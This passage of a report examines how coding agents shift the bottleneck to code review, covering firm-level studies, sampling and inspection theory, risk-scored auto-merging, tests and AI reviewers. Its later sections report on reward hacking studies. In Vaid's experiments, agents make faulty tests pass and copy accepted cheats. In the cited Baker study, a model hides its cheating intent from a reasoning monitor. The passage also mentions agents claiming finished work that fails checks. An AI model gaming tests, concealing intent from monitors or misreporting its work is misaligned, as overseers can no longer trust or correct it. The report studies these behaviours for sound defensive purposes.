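*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer to observing review directly. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, with about 300 million recorded events such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings.

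The firms adopted coding agents at different times. Chen and Stratton use staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each firm's output after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This gives the effect of the agents only if output in the two groups would have changed similarly without them. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depends on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which may have little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The comparison would mislead if firms tended to buy agents when they were already falling behind on their work.

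Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The older AI assistants, which only suggest code, had much smaller effects. All these effects are far below the GitHub estimates, partly because some employees at firms that have adopted an agent seldom use it.

Chen and Stratton measure finished work by counting the tasks, or issues, that teams mark as resolved in the tracking program Jira once the code is in use. The number of resolved issues rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, they trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change. It is also unclear whether firms did the same work with fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall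 of more than 2.9% in total employment but allow for a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs.

Resolved issues measure output better than releases do, because a team that ships twice as many features will normally resolve about twice as many issues. But they don't count work that nobody logs, such as tidying old code or writing a small internal tool. Agents make that kind of work easy, so it may account for some of the missing output.

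Review changed much more than output did. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's report on the August version. The time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of workers who review code rose by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the firms had used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments.

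The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back with changes requested also rose, by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 13%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper. Suppose a firm with those average effects opens 100 changes a month before it adopts agents. Reviewers send back 13 and accept 87 as they are. After adoption, the firm opens 123, and reviewers send back a quarter of them, or about 31. The remaining 92 are only 6% more than before, although the firm is opening 23% more changes. Most of the 31 returned changes will eventually be merged, but each one needs more work from its author and another review.

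One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed, also quoted by Pipeline Mag, worked on a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes. The senior engineer could look at the junior engineer's work about once a week. On that project, *h* is whatever time the senior engineer can spare.

### The November version

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November 2026 with data to August. The figures for this version come from a software engineer's account, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The sample now has fewer firms but more recorded events, about 445 million.

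| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version, as reported by Woodruff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant; more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49%, from opening to merging | +56.1%, from opening to approval |
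| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The estimate for resolved issues is now above the upper limit in the August version. Newer agents may produce work that gets through review more easily, or the change in the sample may explain the difference. Output still grew much less than the number of pull requests.

Woodruff also splits the review time into the wait for a reviewer to start, which grew by 59.9%, and the active review, which grew by 58.5%. The second figure probably includes pauses while the author made corrections. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more working hours on each change, with 35.7% more changes to read, their total work would have more than doubled, but Woodruff reports that review labour rose by an estimated 43.4%. Coding labour fell by 22.7%. Firms were evidently moving people's time towards the bottleneck, as they should under the weak-link argument, but not enough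 to stop delays from growing.

They may have had trouble moving it faster, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews.

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large amounts of agent code by approving it with little scrutiny, and he took the new results as evidence against this. The data suggest that reviewers at these firms were still doing their job, since developers opened more changes without producing more reported bugs. But the number of bug reports in Jira is weak evidence of how serious the bugs were, and Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages.

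This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' evidence of habituation, but the two studies compare different things. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after agents arrived, while Yu and colleagues followed people who were already reviewing agent code. Reviewers could become stricter when agents first arrive and then slowly relax. If so, bug reports at these firms might rise later.

The November version ends with a simulation of the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to nearly three times the level in the slow case. Any model where review is the scarce input would show output rising with faster review, and the exact percentages depend on guesses about how fast both activities will improve. Woodruff still expects managers to take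 the larger number seriously. They could pursue it with smaller changes and better tests, or by letting a model approve more of the code and setting targets for merging quickly. Approval times would fall in both cases, so a manager who watched only those times could not tell whether anyone still understood the changes.

### Why review might have slowed

The simplest explanation is higher volume, which lengthens the queue and the wait for a reviewer to start. But volume doesn't explain why reviewers would send back nearly twice the share of changes once they started reading, because overloaded reviewers would be more likely to skim and approve.

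Worse drafts would explain the extra requests. Pipeline Mag favours this explanation and points out that the average pull request did not get significantly longer, so reviewers were not finding more problems just because they had more code to read. That result differs from the vendor data in the previous section, where changes written with AI were much larger, and the reason isn't clear. In Chen and Stratton's model, agents can affect the quality of code as well as its quantity. However, Jellyfish wrote about a preliminary version of the study, with 500 companies, that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because that version was smaller and Jellyfish supplied the data and sells to these companies.

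Reviewers may instead have become stricter. The junior engineer who waited a week for approvals also said the company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code, a rule introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule lengthens the wait because fewer people can approve a change, and it could lead to more requested corrections even if agents wrote as well as people. Woodruff reports this as one anecdote from 21 interviews. Separating the effect of stricter standards from that of worse drafts would require a blind test, in which reviewers judged changes without knowing whether a person or an agent wrote them.

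Each explanation has a different remedy. Higher volume means a larger *N*, so the firm needs more review hours or fewer changes that require them. Worse drafts mean a higher *p*, and the cheapest fix is probably for the author or the agent to find the faults before review. A stricter rule raises the review cost *r*, but it may also raise *d*, the share of defects that reviewers catch. If it does, removing the rule to speed up review could cost more than it saves. The explanations can all be true at once, and the available figures fit a mixture better than they fit volume alone.

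The choice of firms matters too. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff says, and may insist on review where others would merge without it. Less careful firms could ship more software with the same agents, along with more defects. But Demirer and colleagues studied developers of public code, a very different group, and also found that output grew much less than code. The peculiarities of Jellyfish's customers therefore can't fully explain the result.

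Both studies also describe agents that newer ones have since replaced. The GitHub estimates cover activity up to December 2025, and even the November version of the firm study stops in August 2026. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary of the GitHub study, the researchers predict that AI will ease the human bottlenecks as it improves. Whether it does depends on what improves. An agent that only writes faster raises *a*, and the team with 16 hours of reviewing time still covers 20 changes a week. If a better agent's changes take half as long to check, *φ* doubles and the team covers 40 in the same 16 hours.

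## Reviewing a sample instead of every change

A team that can't read every change could read a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Factories have long faced the same choice with parts from suppliers, and their statisticians worked out much of the relevant mathematics. One of them, W. Edwards Deming, concluded that under certain conditions a buyer should inspect either every part or none.

### The all-or-none rule

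SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule from Deming's book *Out of the Crisis* for deciding whether to inspect parts. The buyer divides the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of defective parts is above this ratio, inspecting all of them is cheapest, and if it is below, inspecting none is. In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a faulty one, so the threshold was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, but the company tested all 60 in each television, wasting nearly $18 per set.

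Deming assumed that inspection finds every defect. Code reviewers find only a share *d*, so review pays when the loss it prevents, *d* × *p* × *L*, exceeds its cost *r*, which means when

*p* > *r* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose *r* is $75, *d* is 0.6 and *L* is $5,000. The threshold, *r*/(*dL*), is then 75/3,000, or 2.5%. The team should review every change if more than 2.5% of changes have a defect, and should review none otherwise.

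To see why the rule has no middle option, suppose the team reviews a randomly chosen fraction *f* of its changes. The monthly cost of review and escaped defects together is

*N* × [*f* × *r* + (1 − *f* × *d*) × *p* × *L*]

Each extra review adds *r* and removes *d* × *p* × *L*, however many reviews the team has already done, so if one review is worth doing, they all are. *N* multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the choice. Higher volume matters only if it changes another variable, for instance if overloaded reviewers catch less and *d* falls. If *d* fell to 0.4 in the illustration, the threshold would rise to 3.75%.

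When there are many changes to review, the last review of the week can also cost more than the first, because delay rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. The team should then stop when one more review would cost more than it saves, which may mean reviewing only some of the changes.

The rule also requires a known and steady *p*. SPC for Excel cautions that a buyer who has stopped routine inspection should still inspect enough to confirm that the supplier's process is stable. In *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, Puntel (1995) argues that companies seldom have the numbers they need. Estimating *p* takes a lot of inspection, *p* drifts, and two careful analysts can get very different figures for *L*, the cost of a missed defect. Puntel thinks analysts overestimate *L* when in doubt, so full inspection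 becomes the habit. A software firm has at least as much trouble estimating *L*, because most escaped defects are minor and a few are disastrous.

Partial review also wins when *p* differs between kinds of change and the team can tell them apart. Suppose that, of 1,000 changes, 200 touch payments and have a 10% defect rate, while 800 are routine and have a 0.5% rate. The average is 2.4%, just under the threshold, so the rule applied to the average would recommend no review at all. Applying it separately to each kind is much cheaper:

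| Illustration with 1,000 changes | Review cost | Escaped defects | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review nothing | $0 | 24 | $120,000 |
| Review everything | $75,000 | 9.6 | $123,000 |
| Review only the payment changes | $15,000 | 12 | $75,000 |

### What a clean sample proves

A team that doesn't know the defect rate *p* can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of changes. If reviewers find no defects in *n* changes, the team can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. This rule of three works because the chance that *n* independent changes are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For example, 300 reviews with no defects put *p* below about 1% at the same confidence level.

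The total number of changes hardly affects how many a team needs to review. If 300 reviewed changes have no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate is about 0.8% if the team made 1,000 changes and 1% if it made a million. Industrial sampling tables show the same pattern. The US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) is designed to reject, with 90% confidence, any batch in which at least 10% of items are defective. The first sample is 34 items for a batch of 401 to 10,000, and only 52 for a batch of more than 100,000.

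This looks like a way to keep the cost of review nearly fixed while volume grows. It is, if the team wants to keep the *rate* of defects below some level. But users suffer from the number of defects, and 1% of 100,000 changes is 1,000 defects a month. A team that wants no more than 10 escaped defects a month needs to establish a lower rate each time volume rises, and the sample grows in step:

| Changes per month | Defect rate equal to 10 defects | Clean reviews needed | Cost at $75 each |
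| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 300 | $22,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $225,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | $2,250,000 |

The team has to read 30% of its changes at every volume, so the amount of review again grows linearly with the number of changes. An exact calculation, which accounts for how much of the total the reviewers have already read, lowers the share to about 24%, but that share doesn't fall with volume either.

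The team can rule out a defect rate of 0.1% only if reviewers also find no defects in the sample. If the true rate at 10,000 changes a month were exactly 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 would contain three defects on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time. For an even chance of a sample with no defects, the agents' defect rate would have to be about 0.023%, less than a quarter of that rate.

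All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every defect they read. If they catch only 60%, then 300 clean reviews show that the rate of defects they would notice is below 1%, and the bound on *p* rises to about 1.7%. Clean reviews put no limit on the rate of defects that reviewers can't recognise. Sampling also does little to improve the code, since reading 300 of 100,000 changes leaves at least 99.7% of the defects in place unless the team uses what it learned to address the others.

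### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests a random sample from a batch, or lot, and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War, according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would leave none to ship. NIST notes that the purpose is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

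A simple sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size and the maximum number of defects allowed in it. Puntel uses a sample of 100 and allows at most two defects. The plan's operating characteristic curve gives the chance of accepting a lot at each defect rate. The table shows points on this curve, calculated with the binomial formula, for reviewers who catch every defect and for reviewers who catch 60% of them.

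| True defect rate of the batch | Chance of acceptance, perfect inspection | Chance of acceptance, 60% caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% | 98% |
| 2% | 68% | 88% |
| 5% | 12% | 42% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 6% |

Perfect inspectors would reject 8% of the batches with a 1% defect rate, an error called the producer's risk if that rate is acceptable. They would accept 12% of the batches with a 5% defect rate, which is the consumer's risk if that rate is too high. A larger sample makes the curve steeper and reduces both errors, but *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that only full inspection separates good batches from bad ones perfectly. The last column shows that human reviewers using this plan, which was designed for bullets, would accept a batch with a 5% defect rate almost half the time.

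Dodge and Romig published tables of ready-made sampling plans, which ASTM, a standards organisation, reproduces. One set limits the risk of accepting any single bad lot. The other limits the average defect rate after inspection, assuming that inspectors check every item in each rejected lot and replace the bad ones. A software team that cares about its monthly total of escaped defects would choose the second set. However, its reviewers would miss 40% of the defects in the batches they read in full, so the average defect rate would be higher than the table's limit.

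Some agent work comes in natural batches. An agent that moves 400 files to a new library might submit 400 similar changes made under the same instructions. Reviewers could read 100 of them and, if they found more than two defects, discard the whole batch, correct the instructions and run the agent again. Redoing the batch costs less than remaking a truckload of parts in a factory. But the team has to either hold the unread changes until the sample has been reviewed or merge them first and be ready to revert them.

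In 1955, Dodge also proposed skip-lot sampling. Once a supplier has had enough lots accepted in a row, the inspector checks only some of the later lots, and returns to checking every lot after a rejection. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) describes the measures statisticians use to evaluate these plans, including how quickly a plan detects a sudden fall in quality.

The same idea would let a team review every change from a new agent and then, after a long clean run, one in ten. If reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the changes they read, they would catch 6% of all defects, so the agent would produce about 17 faulty changes on average by the time reviewers caught one. That average is the same at any defect rate, but an agent whose rate jumped to 50% would produce those 17 much sooner than one whose rate jumped to 5%. Agents are especially likely to change suddenly, because a vendor can replace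 the underlying model overnight. A team that knows the replacement date can return to full review that day instead of waiting until reviewers find a defect.

### Inferring the quality of the unread changes

Baudin (2017) recounts that Deming called acceptance sampling a waste of money and said it guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. Part of the case against it rests on Alexander Mood's 1943 theorem that if a process makes defects independently at a constant, known rate, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

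Suppose an agent has a stable 2% defect rate and submits 1,000 changes, of which reviewers read 100. They should expect 18 defects among the 900 they didn't read, whether the sample contains five defects or none. A bad sample is therefore no reason to read the other 900, since those changes are no worse than usual. Puntel explains that if all lots are equally good, a sampling plan will accept some and reject others, and the accepted lots will be no better than the rejected ones.

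A sample contains information about the lot, because the lot includes the sample. Five defects in the sample mean an expected total of 23 in the lot, compared with 18 if the sample has none. *The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) makes this argument against two of the writers who took Mood's theorem to mean that a sample contains no information about the lot. Barnett also proves that the theorem holds, and that it rules out only using the sample's results to decide whether to inspect the rest of the lot.

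The theorem depends on a constant defect rate, which real processes seldom have. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reports from experience that a model in which the rate varies from lot to lot describes most real lots rather well. When the rate varies, a sample does provide information about the remainder, because it helps show whether that lot's defect rate is high or low. The rule of three works for the same reason, since it applies when *p* is unknown.

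For example, suppose half of an agent's batches come from clear instructions and have a 1% defect rate, while the other half come from ambiguous instructions and have a 10% rate. Before reading anything, a reviewer should expect 5.5% of the changes in a batch to be faulty. If 50 randomly chosen changes are all sound, the expected rate among the rest drops to about 1.1%. If three of the 50 are faulty, it rises to about 9.3%, and the batch should go back. (The example assumes that reviewers miss nothing.)

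Sampling is most useful when a team groups changes by something that affects their quality, such as the agent's instructions, the model version or the part of the codebase. If the team mixes all of an agent's changes from a month, the differences between good and bad batches average out, and the sample gives the team little reason to treat some unread changes differently from others.

### Reading the riskiest changes first

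Financial auditors usually give larger invoices a higher chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, a common method, they pick individual dollars at random and examine the invoices containing those dollars, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Auditors often also examine every item above a certain amount.

A team could sample code the same way, by making each change's chance of review proportional to the loss it might cause. The team would have to guess that loss, because a code change has no stated amount as an invoice does. It can still estimate its overall defect rate if it corrects for the unequal chances. If reviewers read half of the payment changes and 2% of the documentation changes, each defect they find in a payment change counts as two, and each one in a documentation change counts as 50.

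Meta makes this guess with a machine-learning model. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. In the paper's example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, which makes them 13.5 times as likely to cause one as the other changes. If a score sorted defects equally well and the average defect rate were 1%, the riskiest 10% would have a defect rate of 6% and the rest 0.44%. With the 2.5% threshold from the earlier illustration, only the riskiest 10% would be worth reviewing. The cost of review would still grow in proportion to *N*, but it would be one-tenth the cost of reviewing every change.

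Meta uses the risk score in RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Many of the changes come from "runbooks", prepared prompts for routine jobs such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and people have seldom reverted or rejected its changes. RADAR then applies fixed rules, for example to exclude code that falls under financial-reporting law, and checks the risk score. Changes from established runbooks pass this check if they score in the safer half of the scale, but those from most other AI sources must score in the safest fifth. An AI reviewer must also classify every edit as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A person can still reject an approved change during a set waiting period before it merges.

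By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Their median time in review was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed.

The safety figures are less impressive than they look, because RADAR selects changes that seem safe, which would probably have caused fewer incidents than average under any kind of review. A fair test would send some eligible changes to human reviewers at random and compare the outcomes, but Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes randomly. They report no loss of safety after Meta relaxed a cut-off from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. However, their revert and incident figures combine all 535,000 changes, which could hide a moderate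 deterioration. A footnote offers better evidence, though its wording is unclear. It appears to mean that experts examined each incident and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

A team that relies on a risk score also needs to review a small random sample of the changes the score rates as safe. In Meta's example, 40% of the incident-causing changes are outside the flagged group. If a new agent starts making a kind of mistake that the score wasn't trained on, reviewers who read only high-scoring changes may not see it until it causes an incident.

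### When one fault leads to others

The formulas so far assume that changes are independent, but agents that share a model and instructions tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose the 300 clean reviews covered ten changes from each of 30 tasks, and within each task the changes were either all sound or all faulty. The reviewers would have made only 30 independent observations, and the rule of three would put the bound near 10% instead of 1%. Reviewing one change from each of 300 tasks would be far more informative. However, when a mistake is repeated, a reviewer who finds one copy can search for the others.

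Agents can also pick up faults from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. The agents had instructions not to write code specially for the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

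In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

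A codebase is also a shared record of accepted work, and agents search it for examples to follow. If this result carries over, merging a faulty change can raise the defect rate of later changes. The loss from an escaped defect would then include the loss from the later defects it causes. For example, if each defect led to half a new one on average, every escaped defect would eventually result in two defects, including the original. The effective *L* would double, and the threshold for review would fall from 2.5% to 1.25%.

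The experiments also suggest that a team should review its sample before merging. When an honest agent posted a warning about a cheat, 20% of the other agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected code from the record would help.

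The size of the effect in ordinary software work is uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass, which is presumably rare in real projects. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating didn't always last. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks of 256 cheated on their second problem.

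### Deterrence when the author is a model

Puntel thinks the indirect effects of acceptance sampling probably matter much more than the direct ones, because a supplier whose lots keep failing has a reason to improve. Game theorists study this effect with inspection games, in which one player decides whether to follow a rule and the other decides whether to check.

Suppose a developer can save $100 of effort by skipping tests. The firm reviews a share *q* of changes at random, reviewers notice the problem 60% of the time, and a developer who is caught loses $2,000, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The developer gains by skipping tests only if $100 is more than *q* × 0.6 × $2,000, so any *q* above 8.3% deters it. The required share doesn't depend on *N*, and a larger penalty would lower it. Randomly reviewing one change in ten could therefore keep developers careful, even though it would find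 few honest mistakes.

This requires the firm to keep reviewing when there is almost nothing left to find. If it can't commit to that, neither reviewing every change nor reviewing none is stable. Nobody skips tests when every change is reviewed, so the firm is tempted to stop paying for reviews, but then everybody skips them. In equilibrium, the firm reviews at random and developers skip tests at random, just often enough that a review is worth exactly what it costs. This happens at *p* = *r* / (*d* × *L*), the same 2.5% as in the all-or-none rule.

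A coding agent can't lose a bonus, and it may not remember the last review. Vaid tested something close to a penalty by adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and that the agent responsible had been penalised. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, but the experiment can't separate the penalty's effect from the reversal's.

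Penalties during training can change a model more permanently, but not always as intended. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing in its reasoning that it intended to. Reinforcement learning can also make a model pursue a displayed score or balance at the expense of its task, as Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned*. Showing an agent its own review record might therefore teach it to improve the record rather than the code.

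Reducing what an agent gains by cheating avoids the need for a penalty. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 cheated. Vaid recommends also requiring code to pass hidden tests, which an agent can't write code to fit. For the same reason, an agent shouldn't be able to tell which of its changes a person will read.

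The other substitute is to take work away from whatever produces bad changes. Meta, for example, stops a runbook with a poor record from merging automatically. This works without deterring the model, and it gives the people who maintain the runbook a reason to fix it. Because a problem shows up in the record only after it has done some damage, Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day. The limits start low and rise to as many as 2,000 for runbooks with established safety records.

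## Automated tests, scanners and AI reviewers

Sampling saves reviewers' time by leaving most changes unread. An automated check can inspect every change, but someone has to look at what it flags, so it still uses human time as volume grows.

### What false alarms cost

The monthly cost of an automated check is roughly

*F* + *N* × [*k* × *m* + (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *w*) × *t*]

*F* is the cost of set-up and upkeep, *k* is the number of times the check runs on each change, and *m* is the computing cost of one run. The last term is the human time, which depends on *w*, the share of sound changes that the check flags, and *t*, the cost of examining one flag. Here *d* is the share of defects that the check catches, instead of the share a reviewer catches. Only *F* stays the same as *N* grows.

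In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 changes have a serious defect. A checker catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, so it raises 130 flags, of which 35 are right and 95 are false alarms. At ten minutes each, the flags take about 22 hours to examine, including 16 hours on the false alarms. Reading all 1,000 changes at 48 minutes each would take 800 hours, so using the checker takes far less time even though nearly three-quarters of its flags are wrong. However, it misses 15 defects, and at 10,000 changes a month, examining its flags would take 217 hours.

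As agents improve, the team spends more time for each defect it finds. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes have a defect, the same checker raises 7 correct flags and 99 false ones. The time per defect found rises from 37 minutes to two and a half hours, and a developer who opens a flag will usually find nothing wrong. Some developers will stop opening flags, so the team will catch fewer of the defects with the same checker.

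### Tests

Tests are good at catching changes that break old features, because someone has already written down what those features should do. They miss whatever nobody specified, so they don't catch the order page's missing permission check.

Tests raise false alarms too. A flaky test sometimes fails on correct code, perhaps because a server responded slowly. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, the whole suite fails on about 10% of correct changes. Developers usually rerun it, which uses machine time and leads them to distrust failures.

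Agents reduce the effort of writing tests, but an agent that misinterprets the task can put the same mistake into the code and the test. For example, it might write code that wrongly lets any customer see any order, and a test that passes only if customer 7 can see customer 8's orders.

Agents also seem to use a lot of mocks, which stand in for real components such as databases. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock database can return the expected data whatever query it receives, so a test can pass even if the real query is broken. Mocks have legitimate uses, and the study doesn't show that these tests missed more bugs.

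The best large dataset shows little sign in merged code that agents delete failing tests, though GitHub warns that some do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agent-supported and human changes of the same size among 114,134 merged changes in Java projects. The agent-supported changes had at least 50% higher odds of adding tests, 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests, and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them. However, reviewers may have rejected the worst changes before they were merged, and counting edits can't distinguish a weakened test from a corrected one. In Vaid's experiments, agents often cheated when no legitimate code could pass the tests, so the risk is probably greatest when an agent is stuck.

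An agent's claim that it has finished is weaker evidence than a test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its trials passed an external check. The external check matters because the agent can't alter it. Jarmak also warns that a higher score may come from an easier test instead of a better system.

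### Congestion in the test systems

CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed 28 million workflows from September 2025. A workflow is one automated run, typically of a build and its tests. The average number of daily workflows per project rose by 59% in a year, but the median rose by only 4% because most of the growth came from a few very busy teams.

Developers run workflows on feature branches, where they prepare changes, and on the main branch, which holds the shared code. CircleCI uses main-branch runs as a rough measure of what teams ship.

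| Growth in daily workflows over one year | Feature branches | Main branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median team | +15% | −7% |
| 90th percentile | +49% | +1% |
| 95th percentile | +85% | +26% |

On the main branch, 70.8% of workflows succeeded, the lowest share in more than five years. Across all branches, the typical team took 72 minutes to get a failed build working again, 13% longer than the year before. On the main branch alone, it took 59 minutes, slightly less than before.

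A failure on the main branch can hold up everyone, because nobody can safely add to code that is already broken. If a team merges 5 changes a day, 29% of them fail and each repair takes an hour, the branch is broken for about an hour and a half a day. At 20 changes a day, it is broken for nearly six hours, unless some failures overlap. The congestion seems to come from failures and the time people spend repairing them, not from slow machines, since the median workflow took 2.2 minutes, down from 2.7.

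By March 2026, according to CircleCI's follow-up, the success rate on the main branch had recovered to 76.7%. Main-branch activity was flat compared with a year earlier, while feature-branch activity was up 7.7%. The median team needed about five workflows to ship one change, and the computing it bought from CircleCI for each shipped change had risen by 13%. The 20 busiest organisations cut their computing per change by 31% but shipped 72% more, so their total bill rose by 62%. CircleCI's figures for these 20 don't quite fit together, because the first two would raise the bill by only 19%. Scheduled runs that don't belong to any one change may account for some of the difference.

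Agents add their own computing cost when tests fail. In CircleCI's model of a mid-sized project, an agent waits so long for each test result that its stored context expires, and it has to reload the code at about ten times the price. Five rounds cost $25 per shipped change, with $22 going to the language model and $3 to running the tests. CircleCI made this calculation to support a product that returns results faster, and it says actual costs will vary.

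The workflow data have weaknesses too. They don't identify which changes AI wrote, so they can't show that AI caused the failures. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the average run in the top 5% of teams lasted six seconds, which is too short for much testing. CircleCI sells test infrastructure, and its report, *The new reality of software delivery*, lists the consultancy Thoughtworks as its sponsor. Still, the gap between feature and main branches is consistent with Chen and Stratton's finding that pull requests inside firms grew much faster than finished work.

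### Scanners and other static analysis

Static analysis tools, such as linters, type checkers and security scanners, read code without running it, so they can inspect paths that no test exercises. They find faults that follow a recognisable pattern, such as a password left in the code or form data that reaches a database command. They won't find the order page's missing permission check unless someone has specified which pages need one.

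Most of these tools finish in seconds or minutes, so they cost little to run. The share of false alarms varies so much between rules that a single accuracy figure for static analysis would mean little. Bandit's rule about database queries is among the worse ones. Suppose a codebase runs 3,000 queries and passes a third of them in as variables, which is the share Srinivasan and Bleaney found for one library. If the rule flags all 1,000 of those and only 10 are unsafe, 990 of the warnings (99%) are false, and dismissing them at ten minutes each takes 165 hours.

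The team does most of that work once. A scanner reports the same warnings for the same code, so someone can mark the old ones as accepted and have the tool report only new ones. After that, the amount of work depends on how many queries each month's changes add. But an accepted query can become unsafe later, when a change in another module starts feeding it untrusted text.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites benchmark reports in which the latest language models beat traditional scanners at finding security flaws. But a model may give different results each time it checks the same code, so a false alarm may come back after someone has dismissed it.

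### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a change and some of the surrounding code, then writes comments as a colleague would. It can look for faults that have no fixed pattern, so it could in principle notice that the order page never checks who is making the request.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 changes to open-source Python projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later reported and fixed. The best two reviewers found about a third of these bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way, so a team that judged it by its comments would have greatly overestimated how well it catches bugs.

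The test was easier because a model had first removed bugs it classified as impossible to spot from the code, but harder because every remaining bug had already got past whatever review the project gave it. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has released better ones since. The exact percentages also depend on the language models that scored the comments, one of which agreed with the majority of three human experts on 72% of a sample.

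*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether eight leading models could find the problems that human reviewers had noticed in 350 pull requests. When shown only the edited lines, the models found between 15% and 31% of those problems. All eight did worse when they also received more of the surrounding code. So although AI reviewers catch some defects that people let through, they miss most of the problems that people notice.

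AI reviewers also find fault with correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can make a model more likely to reject correct code and to justify the rejection with persuasive but unfaithful explanations. The March version of *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark, found that having a model critique and revise its own review caught more bugs but added a lot of noise. The November version found that the same technique improved both the catch rate and the share of useful comments. The amount of noise measured evidently depends on how the benchmark scores the reviewer.

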